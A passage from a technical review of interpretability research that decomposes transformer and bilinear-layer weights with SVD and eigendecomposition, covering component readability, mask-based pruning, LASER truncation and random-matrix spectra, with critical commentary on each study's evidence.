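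With GPT-3 as the judge, however, the share no longer depended on a component's strength, which Millidge and Black called a major inconsistency. Their prompt may partly explain this, because one of its worked examples gave "prepositions" as the correct theme for a list of very common words and punctuation marks. That example may have led GPT-3 to accept the kind of list that the researchers rejected. GPT-3 also tended to give themes to meaningless lists, and the second prompt only partly corrected this.

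Millidge and Black put random matrices through the same procedure and saw no themes in the resulting lists, so the unembedding does not turn every direction into a sensible list. However, they did not score the random lists with either labelling method. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) makes this kind of comparison with an automated interpretability score for Pythia 125M, a model about as large as GPT-2 small.

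The singular vectors of the MLP input matrices scored 0.0745 on average, compared with 0.0689 for random matrices. The weights of individual neurons scored higher, at 0.0864. The output matrices followed the same order, at 0.0728 for singular vectors, 0.0691 for random matrices and 0.0796 for neurons. This conflicts with Millidge and Black's view that singular vectors are much easier to interpret than neurons, although the averages may include weak components that they would expect to be unreadable. One side of the OV matrices scored much higher, at 0.1164, compared with 0.0695 for random matrices. But the table gives exactly the same scores for the QK matrices, which suggests a copying error, so it is unclear how reliable that figure is.

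### Deleting a component

A readable component might be useful for editing a model. Millidge and Black removed components by subtracting them from the weight matrix, which leaves the others unchanged. They gave GPT-2 medium a prompt that strongly suggests the word "fire" and deleted components of head 3 in layer 22 one at a time. Deleting the fire component reduced the log-probability of "fire" considerably more than deleting other components did, and deleting the ice component increased it.

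This shows that the lists can predict the direction of an effect, at least in a late layer and for a word chosen to suit the component. But Millidge and Black found that deleting one component rarely changed what the model does, apparently because many layers and heads have similar functions.

### Objections

Readers of the post raised several objections, the most technical of which concerned the stability of the singular vectors. When two singular values are equal, the directions of their components are arbitrary, and when they are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can mix the components. For example, if a matrix has 10 and 9.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, replacing each zero with 0.1 turns the singular vectors by about 13 degrees. With 10 and 5 on the diagonal, the same change turns them by only about 1 degree. The graph in the post seemed to show that nearly all of an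 OV matrix's singular values were about 10 or about 0.

Millidge replied that the graph was misleading because its scale had to include the drop to zero after the 64th value. He replotted it and found a roughly exponential decline to about 0.6, with no values that he considered too close together. This only partly answers the objection, because if the strongest value is about 10, such a decline means that neighbouring values differ by about 4% on average, as in the first example. Readable lists don't rule out mixing either, because mixing the two components of head 10 that concern journals and newspapers would produce two more lists about journals and newspapers.

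Another reader raised superposition as an objection. If a model with 768 dimensions uses 10,000 overlapping features, an SVD leaves at least 9,232 of them without a component of their own. Millidge agreed, but suggested that if the model stores similar features in similar directions, a singular vector might represent a useful average of them. He added that the SVD finds the directions a weight matrix stretches most, and that the matrix may not pack features as tightly as the residual stream does. Conjecture was already working on sparse coding, which looks for more directions than there are dimensions, and some later methods split weight matrices into more components than their rank.

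Methods much simpler than a neural network can also produce readable components. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, takes the SVD of a table that counts how often each word occurs in each document. The resulting dimensions are also readable, at least after a further rotation. The reader who raised this thought it could mean either that readable components are poor evidence that a model processes meaning, or that much of what we call processing meaning consists of such associations between words that occur together. Millidge and Black's random matrices can't help decide between these interpretations, because they contain no word statistics. A matrix built from word counts would be a fairer baseline.

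The strongest component is a problem for anyone who wants to keep only the largest singular values. Millidge and Black found that its list almost always consists of the most frequent or the least frequent tokens, and the top component was also hard to interpret in Brown's image classifiers. One of the rare tokens listed for GPT-2 medium contained "GoldMagikarp", which another reader recognised from later research into tokens that make the model behave strangely. The list may therefore reflect something real about the model, but it is little help in understanding what the head does.

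The method also failed on QK matrices. Millidge thought this was because they often depend on grammar or position instead of meaning. For example, some heads attend to whatever token followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, which no list of words could describe. His explanation is plausible, but he did not test it.

The most important objection is that the network may not use the components that people find readable. One reader proposed removing every direction associated with "fire" from the model's direct output and checking its accuracy on sentences that end in that word. Another asked what would happen if all the readable components were deleted, or all the unreadable ones. Millidge had not tried either experiment and suspected that the second would wreck the model. He also accepted that the network might rely on directions that combine several singular vectors.

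### Finding the components that a task needs

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) later tested directly which components a model uses for a task. In *Beyond Components*, they took the SVD of all the QK, OV and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, after adding each layer's bias terms to its matrix. They gave every component a mask, a number between 0 and 1, and trained the masks while leaving the weights fixed. The training minimised the KL divergence between the outputs of the masked and original models plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the masks, so a mask stayed high only if its component was needed for the task.

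The experiments used three tasks. In indirect object identification, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the greater-than task, the text gives the year a period began, such as 1314, and the first two digits of the year it ended, and the model has to supply the rest of the end year. In the pronoun task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". A component counts as kept in the table if its mask was above 0.01.

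| Task | Components kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, masked | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 79% | 70% | 77% |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | not given | 33% |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 77% | 75% | 86% |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the losses as small, but only the pronoun results clearly support this. A KL divergence of 0.21 is about what results when the probability of one of two answers falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which the masked and original models give the same answer. The low exact match on the greater-than task may be partly harmless, since many years are correct, but there is no accuracy figure to confirm this. They also say that their selection gave a much lower KL divergence than keeping the largest singular values or random components, but the appendix that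 is supposed to contain the numbers doesn't include them.

They also did not delete most of the remaining components. In the OV and MLP matrices, a component with a mask of 0 still operates, but takes its input from a slightly different prompt with a different correct answer. It can still supply everything the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. A few per cent of the components therefore carry most of the information that distinguishes one prompt from another, but the model might not be able to perform the task with those components alone. A low mask weakened a component outright only in the QK matrices.

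### Readable components that the task ignores

The pronoun task provides the best evidence that a readable list can mislead. Head 7 in layer 11 has a component whose top tokens include "herself", "her" and "She". Its singular value is 22.07, the largest of the components related to gender or number that Ahmad and colleagues list. Both its words and its strength suggest that it is important, but its mask was only 0.000013. The component's input averaged 0.755 on prompts about men and 0.774 on prompts about women. Multiplying these averages by the singular value gives a push of about 17 towards feminine words in both cases, with a difference of only 0.4.

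The strongest component of head 9 in layer 10 has a similar list of words and a singular value of only 9.15. However, its input averaged −0.273 for men and 0.652 for women, so its push changes by about 8.5 between them. Its mask was 1. Both components are active, but only this weaker one helps the model tell "he" from "she". Finding this out requires running the model on text, because the singular values and words alone don't show it.

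To test whether such components affect the answer, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the inputs of all the gender-related ones with their averages for the opposite gender and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. This turned 83.5% of the model's "he" answers into "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" answers into "he". Doubling the singular values raised the rates to 100% and 67%, and multiplying them by five raised both to 100%. Their claim to flip the pronouns with perfect accuracy depends on this amplification. Without it, the components account for much of the preference for "he", but something else maintains most of the "she" answers.

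Ahmad and colleagues also made some progress with QK matrices by measuring how each component scores the tokens of real sentences instead of reading it as a list of words. Head 6 in layer 9 was already known to help with indirect objects by attending to names. Its strongest component singles out the first token of the text, the seventh separates names from actions such as "went" and "gave", and the 28th gives high scores to names. Their masks were 0.53, 0.64 and 0.97, so the task relied most on the 28th, the weakest of the three. Researchers have confirmed that weak components can matter by deleting them.

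A component that behaves sensibly on real text may still be unnecessary. In the greater-than task, one component of head 1 in layer 9 gave its highest score to the last two digits of the starting year in 90.9% of prompts, but its mask was close to zero. Other components of the same head did this more reliably and had masks of 1. The penalty discourages keeping duplicates, so a low mask can mean that a component is redundant rather than unused by the original model.

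Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular vectors match the network's own functions. The masks can't test this assumption, because they can only strengthen or weaken the components the SVD produces. The evidence also comes from one small model and three narrow tasks.

### Measuring components against what a layer writes

Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, applied the SVD to MLP layers across the GPT-2 family. They treated each component as a detector that responds to a pattern in the input, coupled to an effector that determines what the component writes. They then calculated each component's direct contribution to a particular prediction and ranked components by that contribution rather than by singular value or word list.

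They report that this finds the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second model, such as sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from the network's activity. They also emphasise that their components remain faithful to the original weights. But any SVD that keeps all its components reproduces the weights exactly, so this faithfulness doesn't show that a few components are enough. A component's direct contribution also omits any effect it has through later layers.

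Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, a preprint from the company Aquin Labs, measured how much of a layer's output lies along its singular vectors. They ran Gemma-2-2B, Google's 26-layer language model, on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text. For the MLP output matrices, the average singular vector accounted for 1.2–1.6% of the squared length of the layer's output, after subtracting the share for a random direction. When they divided each matrix into blocks of columns and decomposed the blocks separately, the average rose to 10.7–17.2% in all but the last of the layers they list. They concluded that an SVD of the whole matrix summarises the output poorly.

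Their own numbers are evidence against this. With their default settings, they compared 36 components of each kind. The singular vectors of a whole matrix are perpendicular, so 36 of them can account for at most 100% of the output, or 2.8% each on average. An average of 1.2–1.6% means they account for roughly half of it, which is a lot for 36 components out of 2,304. The components from separate blocks can overlap, and many of them must, since 36 times 10.7% is almost 400%.

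In a second experiment, Manvi and Tajreen tested whether a direction's word list predicts its effect on the model. They added directions from their block-by-block decomposition to the residual stream, ranked the tokens by how much their logits changed, and compared this ranking with the one the unembedding gives. In the last layer, the rank correlation was about 0.91 for MLP directions and 0.75 for attention directions. In the first six layers, it was between −0.03 and 0.07 for the MLP and between 0 and 0.53 for attention. Later layers evidently transform what early ones write, so an early component's word list may have little to do with its effect on the output, even if the list is readable.

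## Layers built so that their weights can be decomposed exactly

An SVD of GPT-2's MLP matrices describes each matrix separately and leaves out the non-linear function between them, which can change what the layer computes. Suppose a layer has one input, x, and two neurons, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). If the next matrix adds the two, the output is the absolute value of x. If it subtracts the second from the first, the output is x itself. The first matrix is the same in both cases, so decomposing it can't show which function the layer computes. Multiplying the two matrices together doesn't reveal the absolute value either, because its weights cancel to zero, as they do for InceptionV1's boundary detectors.

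A ReLU layer acts like a single matrix plus a constant as long as the same neurons stay active. The input space therefore divides into many regions, each with a different matrix and constant (*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, 2026). To find out which matrix and constant apply, a researcher has to supply an input and see which neurons are active (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, *Bilinear Decomposition*, 2024).

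A bilinear layer uses multiplication instead of a ReLU. It has two weight matrices, W and V, and computes g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Each neuron's output is the product of two weighted sums of the inputs. The layer is still non-linear, since doubling x quadruples the output, but no neuron switches on or off. Many current language models use a similar layer, the gated linear unit, which passes one of the two sums through a non-linear function before multiplying. In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) proposed leaving out that function to make networks easier to analyse.

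### From products to a sum of squares

Let wₐ and vₐ be the rows of W and V that belong to neuron a. The neuron outputs (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x), which equals xᵀ(wₐvₐᵀ)x. The matrix wₐvₐᵀ has rank one, and its entry in row i and column j is the neuron's weight on the product of inputs i and j.

To explain one output direction u, such as the score for the digit 5, we multiply each neuron's output by uₐ and add the results. The output along u is xᵀBx, where the interaction matrix B is the sum of uₐwₐvₐᵀ over all neurons. B has one row and one column per input. If another matrix P follows the neurons, Pᵀu replaces u in the sum.

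Input i times input j is the same as input j times input i, so only the sum of the two corresponding entries of B matters. We can replace both with their average, which makes B symmetric and leaves the output unchanged for every x. A symmetric matrix always has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … of length one, with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, so

xᵀBx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each component is the squared projection of the input onto one eigenvector, multiplied by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. The sum of all the components equals the layer's non-linear output along u for every input, so the only loss comes from dropping components.

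Because B is symmetric, its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. By the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping the k eigenvalues furthest from zero therefore gives the rank-k matrix whose entries are closest to those of B. The error in the output is at most the largest absolute value of the dropped eigenvalues times the squared length of the input.

Without constants, a bilinear layer can produce only products of pairs of inputs. Adding a constant to each of the two sums it multiplies also gives it linear terms. The decomposition still works if we append an extra input that always equals 1.

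### A two-dimensional example

Let W have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), let V have rows (1, 4) and (0, 1), and let u = (1, 1). The first neuron computes x₁(x₁ + 4x₂) and the second computes x₂², so the output is x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + x₂². The matrix B has rows (1, 4) and (0, 1). Averaging its off-diagonal entries, 4 and 0, gives the symmetric version, with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1).

Its eigenvalues are 3, with eigenvector (1, 1)/√2, and −1, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. The output is therefore 1.5(x₁ + x₂)² − 0.5(x₁ − x₂)², which expands to the original expression. Separate SVDs of W and V would be misleading. W has equal singular values, so its components are arbitrary. The strongest component of V responds to the direction (0.23, 0.97), which is almost entirely the second input, although the output is symmetric in the two inputs.

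Keeping only the component with eigenvalue 3 retains 90% of the sum of B's squared entries. For the input (1, 1), the truncated layer gives the correct output, 6. For (1, 0) it gives 1.5 instead of 1, and for (1, −1) it gives 0 instead of −2. The truncated layer can never give a negative output, because its only term is a square with a positive coefficient.

### Digit classifiers

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Its standard classifier converts the 784 pixels of an image to 512 numbers, passes these through one bilinear layer with 512 neurons, and computes a score for each of the ten digits. Each digit's score corresponds to an output direction, whose interaction matrix has up to 512 eigenvectors.

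Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero. The researchers kept up to 30 eigenvectors per digit in models with layer sizes from 30 to 1,000, and measured how well the truncated models classified digits. They report that keeping "only a handful" of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by 0.01%, which would be one image in MNIST's test set of 10,000. This is direct evidence that a few components are enough to classify the digits, but MNIST is an easy dataset, and a harder task may need many more.

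The researchers also checked whether the components recur when they train the model again. Between runs, the strongest eigenvectors for the same digit had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, generally higher in larger models.

An eigenvector can be converted back to pixels and viewed as an image. The strongest positive ones resemble a whole digit or a stroke typical of it. For the digit 5, two respond to the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. In a similar classifier for pictures of clothing, the eigenvectors pick out edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Because each component squares its input, an image and its exact negative activate it equally.

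Negative eigenvalues, which lower a digit's score, are as important as positive ones. The two largest in magnitude for the digit 5 are −0.18 and −0.16, while the largest positive one is 0.14. One negative eigenvector responds to an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 should have a horizontal stroke. A badly drawn 5 in the test set activated the positive components for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The model classified it correctly only because the negative components lowered the score for 5 much less than the scores for the other two.

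Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a puzzle with a known answer. In the puzzle, a classifier outputs "true" if an image resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or the same picture with light and dark reversed. They trained a bilinear model on this rule and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue, 0.19, was far larger than the rest. Its eigenvector matched the picture and was enough to do the task. The original puzzle used an ordinary network, to which the method doesn't apply.

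### How regularisation changes the eigenvectors

Without regularisation (measures that discourage a network from memorising its training data), the eigenvectors put large weights on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Adding random noise to the training images removed much of this and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Test accuracy rose from 97.6% without noise to 98.1% at moderate levels, then fell to 97.2% at the highest. Dropout, which randomly disables neurons during training, did not remove the weights on stray pixels.

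Pearce and colleagues contradict themselves on whether noise reduces the number of components. In their main text, they write that more noise gives a lower-rank spectrum, and they cite an appendix as support. But in that appendix, they report that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduces it. The appendix is more likely to be right, since they measured the two effects separately there. Getting clearer components may therefore require a different training method from getting fewer components.

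The researchers also used the eigenvectors to design attacks without running the model. They built faint patterns that, when added to any image, reduced accuracy more than scrambled versions did. For an unregularised model, they did this using only edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images. A truncated model could keep its accuracy on ordinary images and still differ from the original on images with these patterns added.

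### Predicting features in language models

A language model's hidden layers have no predefined output directions like those for the ten digits in a digit classifier. Pearce and colleagues instead took directions from sparse autoencoders trained on the activity of models with bilinear MLP layers. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they examined a feature that raises the probability of positive words such as "good". The feature is active on negations such as "not", but only when the input also contains something negative.

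This is close to multiplying two inputs. The product x₁x₂ equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², so it has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of the same size. The feature's interaction matrix similarly has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Predictions from their two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 when the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this example.

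They then studied many features in this model and in two larger ones, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. Approximations that kept only one eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activation, and with two eigenvectors the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. These figures cover only inputs on which the feature was active, so they don't show how often the approximation would be active when the feature was not. A correlation of 0.65 also accounts for only about 42% of the variance.

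The result depends heavily on the autoencoder. The researchers trained five larger ones on the same layer of the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before. The average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoders' error in reconstructing the layer's output fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The layer's weights were identical each time, so a low correlation may reflect the chosen directions more than the layer. Pearce and colleagues did not report how well any of the language models predicts text with its bilinear layers truncated, so the evidence for low rank is much weaker for language than for digits.

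### The cost of building a model this way

Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear layers with SwiGLU, a widely used gated unit, in small language models. After the same amount of training data, cross-entropy loss was 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.321 for SwiGLU, which needed 6% less data to match the bilinear model. With equal training time, the difference almost disappeared. Riggs, in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, found bilinear and SwiGLU layers about equal in models of around 500 million parameters. Also replacing the attention layers with a polynomial version required about 4% more data. However, the variants did much worse in his smaller models, and he put the plausible range for the attention change at 15% worse to 10% better. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, report comparable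 performance in game-playing agents.

The larger obstacle is that almost nobody deploys such models. According to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a bilinear layer has to be trained from scratch. However, Pearce and colleagues had some success converting TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the non-linear function from its gated units during 400 million tokens of further training. Its loss ended at 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy that received the same training without the change. The converted model can be decomposed, but it may not work in the same way as the original.

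Another option is to approximate an ordinary network without changing it. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derived formulas for the quadratic function closest to a given ReLU or gated layer, assuming that the inputs follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution or a mixture of them. The eigenvectors of this function describe the approximation exactly, but the layer only roughly. For an MNIST classifier, the quadratic function accounted for over 95% of the variance in the outputs, measured on artificial inputs that imitate the digits. Higher-degree polynomials need so many coefficients that Belrose and Rigg consider them infeasible for large layers, so the method is of little use when the quadratic fit is poor.

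### Several layers together

The sum of squares describes one layer. If a second bilinear layer follows, it multiplies quadratic expressions together, so an eigendecomposition of a single matrix no longer covers the whole computation. Two layers produce terms with four inputs, and L layers can produce terms with 2ᴸ inputs. With 512 inputs, a symmetric quadratic form has 131,328 separate coefficients, while a form with four inputs per term has about 2.9 billion.

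*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that avoids writing out these coefficients. It first works from the input to the output, rewriting each layer so that its output directions are perpendicular and equally strong, and moving whatever remains into the next layer. It then works backwards, calculating how much each direction between two layers contributes to the network's final output, and deletes those that contribute least.

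Dooms and colleagues tested this on photographs of house numbers, because linear models can already solve MNIST. A network with three bilinear layers reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for a ReLU network. Deleting about 70% of the dimensions between layers did not reduce accuracy, and deleting 90% reduced it slightly. When each layer was decomposed separately with SVD, between 83 and 229 dimensions appeared to matter at each point in the network, whereas the new algorithm found between 2 and 13. Dooms and colleagues also proved a bound on the error in the combined weights, but not on the increase in the network's loss.

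Two such networks can also be compared by their weights. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) define a similarity score that equals 1 only if the networks compute the same function, up to a positive scale factor. They trained an image classifier to label any picture containing a small black diamond as a 9. The score detected this change, but comparing outputs on images without the diamond did not. Such a score could measure the loss from truncation without test data. But it averages over Gaussian noise instead of real images or text, so a score slightly below 1 doesn't guarantee that two networks behave alike on real inputs.

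### A separate set of eigenvectors for each output

The digit classifier has ten output directions, so a layer of 512 neurons can have up to 5,120 eigenvectors. The eigenvectors for one digit are perpendicular to one another but overlap with those for other digits, so an image that matches one component may also activate others. In the model trained on children's stories, the autoencoders have about 2,000 features per layer. Even two eigenvectors per feature would give about 4,000 directions to interpret, more than the layer's 2,048 neurons.

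Pearce and colleagues also tried a method that does not require choosing which outputs to analyze. They flattened the interaction matrix for each of the ten digits into one row of a table and took the table's SVD, which finds combinations of digits that share similar interactions. The strongest combination separated digits with a prominent vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from those with a horizontal one, especially 5. Weaker combinations were harder to describe, and for MNIST they found the results no easier to interpret than separate decompositions for each digit.

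Superposition remains a problem because the eigenvectors of any one interaction matrix must be perpendicular, while features in superposition have overlapping directions. Pearce and colleagues expect this constraint to make components harder to interpret when many eigenvalues are large. They suggest replacing the eigendecomposition with a sparse method that allows directions to overlap.

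## Removing singular components from language models and testing what they can still do

Pearce and colleagues left open how well a language model predicts text after truncation. Researchers have tested this on ordinary transformers by deleting components from the trained weights, but their results seem to conflict. In some experiments a model answered more questions correctly after losing most of a matrix's weak components, while in others it became much worse at predicting text after losing only the weakest few per cent.

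### Truncation that improves accuracy

The best-known case of truncation helping a model is layer-selective rank reduction, or LASER. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) truncated one matrix at a time, without further training. To apply LASER, the user chooses a layer, a type of matrix within it (one of the four attention matrices or two MLP matrices), and the fraction of components to keep.

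The most detailed experiments used GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The questions came from CounterFact, a set of facts such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, with three differently worded prompts for each fact. Removing most of the components of the attention matrices had little effect on the answers. Truncating the MLP matrices made the answers worse in early layers but better from about layer 20 of 27, and the largest improvements came from truncating the MLP input matrix.

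The best single truncation raised GPT-J's accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%, and truncating several layers by different amounts raised it to 29.2%. If the model answered a question correctly at one level of truncation, it also did so at more severe levels.

Sharma and colleagues then searched for the best truncation of an MLP matrix on eight tasks in three models: GPT-J, the older and smaller RoBERTa, and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after truncation.

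| Task | RoBERTa | GPT-J | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (CounterFact) | 17.3 → 19.3 | 13.1 → 24.0 | 35.6 → 37.6 |
| Facts (WikidataQA) | 28.0 → 30.7 | 51.8 → 65.9 | 59.5 → 62.0 |
| Long open-ended answers (HotPotQA) | 6.1 → 6.7 | 19.6 → 19.5 | 16.5 → 17.2 |
| True or false claims (FEVER) | 50.0 → 52.3 | 50.2 → 56.2 | 59.3 → 64.5 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 56.2 → 56.2 | 54.9 → 55.6 | 50.5 → 56.2 |
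| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1 → 41.8 | 37.1 → 38.3 | 44.8 → 63.4 |
| Gender from a biography | 87.5 → 93.7 | 70.9 → 97.5 | 75.5 → 88.4 |
| Profession from a biography | 64.5 → 72.5 | 75.6 → 82.1 | 85.0 → 86.7 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases, but the median gain was only 3.7 points. Some of the starting accuracies were also very low. RoBERTa and GPT-J began at about 50% on true-or-false claims, roughly the accuracy of random guessing.

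In six of the 24 cases, the log-loss on the answers got worse, including the case with the largest accuracy gain in the table. Truncation raised GPT-J's accuracy at inferring gender from a biography by 26.6 points, but it also raised the loss from 3.86 to 4.20. A loss of 4.20 corresponds to a probability of about 1.5% for the right word, down from 2.1%. Accuracy on this task depends only on whether the right word is more probable than the other candidate, so the truncated model chose better between the two words even though it gave both of them very little probability.

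### The search and its cost

Sharma and colleagues chose the best setting for each model and task on 20% of the data and measured accuracy on the other 80%. This guards against choosing settings that happen to suit the test questions, but it doesn't show that a setting chosen for one task works for another. The search is also large, since the 15 levels of truncation they plotted for GPT-J would make 810 settings across two MLP matrices in each of 27 layers. Their results are therefore evidence that a suitable truncation often exists for a given task, but not that deleting weak components is generally harmless.

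On ordinary text from the Pile, truncating an MLP input matrix in GPT-J raised perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, from 4.8 to 5.0. Truncating an output matrix raised it to 4.9. The first increase adds only about 0.04 to the cross-entropy, but it means that the deleted components had helped the model predict ordinary text.

LASER is now mainly of historical interest. The models it was tested on date from 2019 to 2023 and are far smaller than current ones, and later researchers have tried to replace its search. *Compress to Impress* (2025) calls the search impractical because it needs a pass over a large dataset for every matrix. It instead uses only 100 examples to calculate how the loss would change if each singular value changed slightly. If G is the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, the derivative with respect to σᵢ is uᵢᵀGvᵢ. A positive value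 means that weakening the component would reduce the loss. These derivatives show which matrices matter most for adapting the model to the task, so there is no need to truncate each matrix in turn.

### What the deleted components answer

To find out why truncation helped, Sharma and colleagues kept only the components that LASER deletes. They tested GPT-J on questions that it answered correctly only after truncation. The original model often answered these with a very common word such as "the" or "of".

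With only the deleted components, the model produced either a common word or a wrong answer of the right kind. In Sharma and colleagues' examples, the model gives Russian as the original language of the film *Hussar Ballad* when it uses only the strong components, and Portuguese when it uses only the weak ones. Asked for the twin city of Wellington, it answers Sydney with the strong components and "Of" with the weak ones. Sharma and colleagues hypothesise that the strong and weak components lead to different answers, and that combining them produces a kind of average, which is often a generic word.

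The choice of questions weakens this evidence. The model answers every one of them correctly with the truncated matrix and incorrectly with the full matrix, so the deleted components must be pushing it away from the right answer on these questions. Those components may behave differently on other text, and the rise in perplexity suggests that they do.

A simpler explanation, that the weak components of late layers make common words more likely, would also account for much of the gain. "The" is a good continuation of "The twin city of Wellington is", but it scores as a wrong answer. If the explanation is right, deleting those components would move up specific answers that the model already ranked just below "the". It would also make predictions of ordinary text slightly worse, because ordinary text is full of common words. This explanation doesn't cover why the deleted components sometimes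 produce a wrong language or profession, so some conflict between answers may also be involved.

They also found that the facts GPT-J recovered were mostly ones rarely mentioned in its training data, which fits either explanation. The model probably scores the correct answer lower when the fact is rare, so a generic word or a rival answer can more easily outscore it.

### The spectrum of a random matrix

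LASER uses the order of the singular values to choose which components to remove, but a component with a small singular value is not necessarily noise. Judging whether a singular value is unusual requires knowing what singular values a matrix of random numbers would have.

Take a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is no larger than n, and let its entries be independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the matrix is large, nearly all its singular values lie between ν₋ = s(√n − √m) and ν₊ = s(√n + √m). The Marchenko–Pastur law, published in 1967, gives their distribution within these limits. The density at a singular value ν is

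P(ν) = √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (π m s² ν)

The MLP matrices in GPT-2 small are 768 by 3,072. For a random matrix of that shape with s = 1, the limits are 27.7 and 83.1, so the weakest component of pure noise is about a third as strong as the strongest. Singular values of 10 and 150 would both fall outside these limits. In a square matrix the lower limit is zero, so no singular value can be unusually small.

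In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the weights of three language models with this law: BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, the weights are random and follow the law, so any departures should come from training. The query matrices, which form part of the QK matrix, had many singular values above the law's upper limit, while the attention output matrices stayed close to the law. Several non-square matrices also had values below the lower limit, including the MLP matrices of BERT and Pythia and the key and value matrices of Llama.

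They then compared each matrix with the inputs its layer receives from real text. They calculated the eigenvectors of the inputs' covariance matrix, which measures how much the input numbers vary and how they vary together. For each singular vector of the weights, they recorded the largest cosine similarity with any of these eigenvectors. In BERT's MLP input matrix, this similarity exceeded 0.5 for components outside the Marchenko–Pastur limits, at both the strong and the weak end, and was much lower for those in between. For comparison, the largest similarity between a random direction and any of 768 perpendicular ones is only about 0.12.

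In Pythia, the strongest components began to match the data within the first 1,000 training steps, while the weakest components in the MLP matrices did so only late in training. So the weakest components are not just left over from the random starting weights.

Staats and colleagues conclude that the weak components capture significant directions in the data, but their measure doesn't fully establish this. The covariance matrix has an eigenvector for every dimension, including dimensions in which the inputs hardly vary. The similarity score takes the best match regardless of the variance along that eigenvector. A weak component could therefore match one of these low-variance directions, and deleting the component would then do no harm.

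A small singular value could also match a direction in which the inputs are very large. The layer would then need the small value to scale the signal down to a useful size, and truncation would remove that signal completely. Only deleting the components can distinguish between these cases.

### Deleting a tenth of the components at a time

Staats and colleagues sorted the components of each matrix by strength and divided them into ten equal groups. They then deleted one group from every matrix of one type, such as all of Pythia's query matrices, and measured the rise in perplexity on text from books.

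Deleting the strongest tenth of the components did great damage in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, deleting weaker tenths did progressively less damage, as expected from their smaller singular values. In the MLP input and output matrices, however, deleting the weakest tenth did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle. These are also the matrices in which Pythia has singular values below the Marchenko–Pastur limit.

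Their second experiment used BERT and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. When they deleted the weakest tenth of the components before fine-tuning BERT on the questions, its accuracy stayed within the variation between five training runs. When they deleted the weakest tenth after fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply. A later version of the work, *Small Singular Values Matter* (NeurIPS 2025), reports that the weakest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups after fine-tuning.

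Staats and colleagues infer that fine-tuning stores what it learns mainly in the weak components. But only a model fine-tuned after the deletion has a chance to repair the damage, so the difference between it and a model that loses the components after fine-tuning may reflect that repair rather than where the new knowledge is stored. A fairer comparison would fine-tune both models again after the deletion.

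They also warn that pruning a model after alignment training could undo the alignment. This is speculation, because they tested only fine-tuning on BoolQ, but it is worth checking before truncating a deployed model.

One of their smaller experiments shows why a matrix that agrees with the Marchenko–Pastur law can still be necessary. They trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10. The first, with all its layers trained, reached 53.5% accuracy. The second, with its first two layers left at their random starting values and only the rest trained, reached 46%. They then deleted components from the first two layers of each network until the sum of those layers' singular values had fallen by 80%. The fully trained network still reached 50%, while the network with random layers fell to chance accuracy. Its later layers had learned to use details of the random signal, so those details mattered even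 though training hadn't produced them.

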